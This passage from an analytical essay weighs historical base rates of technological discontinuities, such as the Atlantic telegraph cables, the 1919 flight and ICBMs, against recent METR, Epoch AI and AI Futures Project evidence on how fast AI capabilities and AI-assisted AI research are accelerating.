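The 32 percent figure is the chance of finding such a jump anywhere in a trend's recorded history, which can cover thousands of years. Someone worried about AI takeoff cares about one stretch, when AI passes through human ability, and the chance of a jump in a single stretch must be lower. The yearly rate implies about a 1 percent chance per decade, which is probably too low, because the rate averages in centuries when little happened and AI may make a great deal of progress in a decade. The 14 percent figure seems the best starting point because it is based on progress instead of years.

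Even 14 percent is probably high, because the researchers picked trends that they thought might contain large jumps. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Nuño Sempere ran into the same problem in an independent check, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He had heard about the Great Eastern because it was surprising, so it was little help in estimating base rates, and he suggested working through a list of engineering fields instead. However, AI Impacts studied some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would bias the figure downward.

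Four of the ten events are Atlantic crossings: the two cables, the first nonstop flight in 1919, and the first intercontinental missile in 1957. Counting the two cables as one event, for the reasons given earlier, leaves nine. The 32 percent and the 14 percent would stay the same, because message speed would still have a jump and the total progress would be no smaller.

Counting the cables as one jump weakens the evidence that one large jump leads to another. Only two of the 38 trends had more than one large, robust jump, and both measure speed across the Atlantic, one for messages and the other for military payloads. Merging the cables leaves only the payload trend, which jumped with the 1919 aircraft and again with the missile.

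AI Impacts' view has changed. Its earlier *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to think a large jump in AI was more likely than the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) At that point AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. By April 2020 it had 15 events with robust jumps and 48 more doubtful ones, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

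Grace had previously taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. Then the team received better suggestions and found jumps where it wasn't particularly looking. Part of the increase in examples also comes from a more systematic method, which detects departures from trend that nobody would notice by eye.

### Progress that doesn't count until it crosses a threshold

A base rate is more useful if the mechanism behind the old jumps could also operate in AI. Of those jumps, the 1919 flight has the clearest explanation. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aircraft could not fly the required distance of about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of improvement in their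 speed had no effect on the Atlantic record. When aircraft could fly far enough, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and it needs about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the ocean. Any missile that could make the crossing would therefore beat the aircraft record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improving faster than aircraft could have forecast the jump.

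The 1858 cable fits this explanation well. Telegraphs on land had been faster than ships for years, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until someone laid a long enough cable. An observer could have predicted roughly what would happen, because submarine cables were getting longer and Thomson had estimated in 1856 how many words a minute an Atlantic cable could carry.

The 1866 cable had no new distance to cover, but it fits the pattern if it is treated as the rest of the jump that began in 1858. Aircraft crossed the Atlantic at their full speed in 1919, whereas the damaged 1858 cable ran far below the rate it had reached on land. Much of the speed that telegraphy could already offer therefore did not reach the Atlantic until 1866.

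AI could have thresholds of this kind. AI Impacts considers the argument that a machine needs some minimum ability in every part of a job before it can replace a person. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far above human level. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough to go on sale might already be much better than people at noticing bicycles.

AI Impacts has two replies. First, people can use a machine for the parts it does well before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. Second, if reaching a threshold would be very valuable, companies will spend heavily to reach it early. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 meters a second, gunmakers would pay almost a hundred times as much to build one, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. Nuclear weapons seem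 to have followed this pattern, with an enormous jump in explosive power per unit of weight and no clear jump in cost-effectiveness.

The reply about partial use looks strong for AI research. A half-finished transatlantic cable carries no messages across the ocean, but an AI system that can do half of a researcher's tasks already speeds up research, so the effect should show up in the data before AI can do the whole job. The reply is weaker for any ability that is useless until every part of it works.

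### Poor first versions

Korzekwa (2022) finds in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a new technology is nearly always of little practical use, and that rapid improvement tends to follow. The cables fit this pattern better than almost any other example. His examples include the first Atlantic cable and the first transatlantic flight, which took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing.

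Korzekwa's explanation is that people trying to reach a milestone give up everything else to get there. The 1919 crew flew a bomber modified for range, which was no longer much use as a bomber. The first version then has many obvious faults to fix, and its builders can learn from using it. The 1858 and 1866 cables fit this pattern closely. Korzekwa also observes that experts often disagree about basic matters until a technology works, as Thomson and Whitehouse did. He blames the 1858 cable's failure on their disagreement. This is a simpler account than Hunt's, in which the cable was already faulty before Whitehouse applied his coils.

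High-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at unusually warm temperatures, developed in a similar way. The first of a new family, in 1986, was 26 years ahead of the trend, and the next, in 1987, was 140 years ahead. Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

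Korzekwa is just as cautious, and puts the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at about 50 percent. Most of his examples began as candidates for the discontinuity project. The first nuclear weapon is a clear exception, because the Manhattan Project solved many practical problems before it tested anything.

If AI follows the pattern, an important new ability will first appear in a system that doesn't work very well, and a much more valuable or dangerous one will soon follow. Korzekwa adds that a multibillion-dollar government effort might skip the poor version. The interval between the two could be short. It was one year for the superconductors and eight for the Atlantic cable, but the cable took that long largely because Field struggled to raise money and then lost a cable at sea, and neither problem has a close counterpart in AI today.

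### Objections to the comparison

Narrow measures jump more often than broad ones. Sixteen of AI Impacts' trends track what it calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the product's whole purpose. Those trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the doubtful ones, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The speed of a 25-word message is also a narrow measure, since it leaves out cost, capacity and reliability. A forecaster should therefore expect fewer jumps in something as broad as AI's effect on the economy. Broad measures can still change abruptly when a fast-growing new technology overtakes the old one, as rockets did with altitude records.

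Another objection is that AI Impacts measures jumps in calendar years. A fast-moving field can leap a long way without getting ten years ahead of its trend, so the absence of a ten-year jump in AI would be very little comfort. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model completes about half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a sudden 78-fold gain, the size of the one in 1866, would equal less than four years of progress, and AI Impacts would not count it. Yet it would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about two working weeks. Even a moderate discontinuity would require a sudden gain of about 145,000-fold, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of more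 than 70 working years.

The third objection is that people improve what they are paid to improve, so the things they care about most should progress steadily. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt takeoff. Yudkowsky points to the evolution of humans from apes, in which a modest change in the brain led to language, science and nuclear bombs. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so easy improvements remained, whereas AI companies will look for any small change that makes a product much better.

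The history of the cables partly supports Christiano's view. Newspapers and merchants paid for faster news and mostly got it in small steps. But nobody could cross the last stretch of ocean in small steps, so the record jumped there despite the demand. More historical cases won't settle whether AI has a similar gap, because that depends on facts about AI itself.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the exchange and what he calls "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one analogy with another. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, chess programs and ships. Alexander cites Grace's collection as a source of examples of gradual progress, although it also contains ten large jumps, one of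 them a ship. Either side could use the cables as an example, Yudkowsky by treating them as two abrupt jumps and Christiano by treating them as a single project that took twelve years to get right.

A systematic count is meant to prevent this kind of selection, and it is better than trading favorite examples. But AI Impacts still had to choose the trends, and the choice of curve alone can reduce the 1866 jump from more than 1,300 years to about 12. Sempere found a similar effect for trips around the world: Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend in travel time, but 27.5 years ahead when Sempere took logarithms.

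The last objection seems to me the most damaging to any forecast from base rates: AI could advance extremely fast without a discontinuity.

If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each improvement could make the next one come slightly sooner. AI Impacts accepts that this feedback would not strictly be a discontinuity, because no single step has to be large, but says it could look much like one to people living through it. It doubts that the loop would be unusually strong, since most feedback loops never come to dominate. Christiano expects runaway growth of this kind, but thinks that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

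### Have AI's own trends bent or jumped?

AI Impacts examined only two AI trends, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its earlier course. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a 2012 program that greatly advanced image recognition, was also only a few years ahead. Much better data now exist, but researchers disagree about which curve fits them.

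METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an exponential curve fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

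Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. They suggest that the apparent exponential is made up of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, growth will level off unless there is another breakthrough. They concede that the data alone can't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

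Results since then count against an early plateau. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast of a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early that year. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted what came next. Three measures showed clear acceleration. The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, in which reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on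 mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so the speedup may be narrower than it looks.

Grace's observation about growth rates would lead one to expect a step up followed by a steeper line. At least in time horizons, the step was far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

The newest evidence concerns AI's contribution to its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an investigation inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other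 developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is not a discontinuity, because it puts a developer one year ahead of the old trend after one year, never ten years ahead in a single step. Progress could still become very fast if the acceleration compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

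The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

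These forecasts also depend on the choice of curve. An exponential extrapolation of how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work with AI gives mid-2028 for the automated researcher, while a model that includes feedback from automation gives February 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already noted in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that this can lead to very different predictions.

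Even the right curve wouldn't show which real-world abilities come at which level. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* makes this point about a steady line on a graph. Similarly, a cable's message speed in knots didn't show how long the line would last or how much merchants would gain from it.

None of this recent work relies on the AI Impacts cases. Epoch AI fits curves to AI data alone, as do Ge and colleagues, and every method that Lifland and colleagues list extrapolates or models AI progress directly. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote both the AI Impacts investigation and the November forecast, so the forecasters know of the older work. They now have much direct evidence about AI, so they have less need for a base rate from other technologies.
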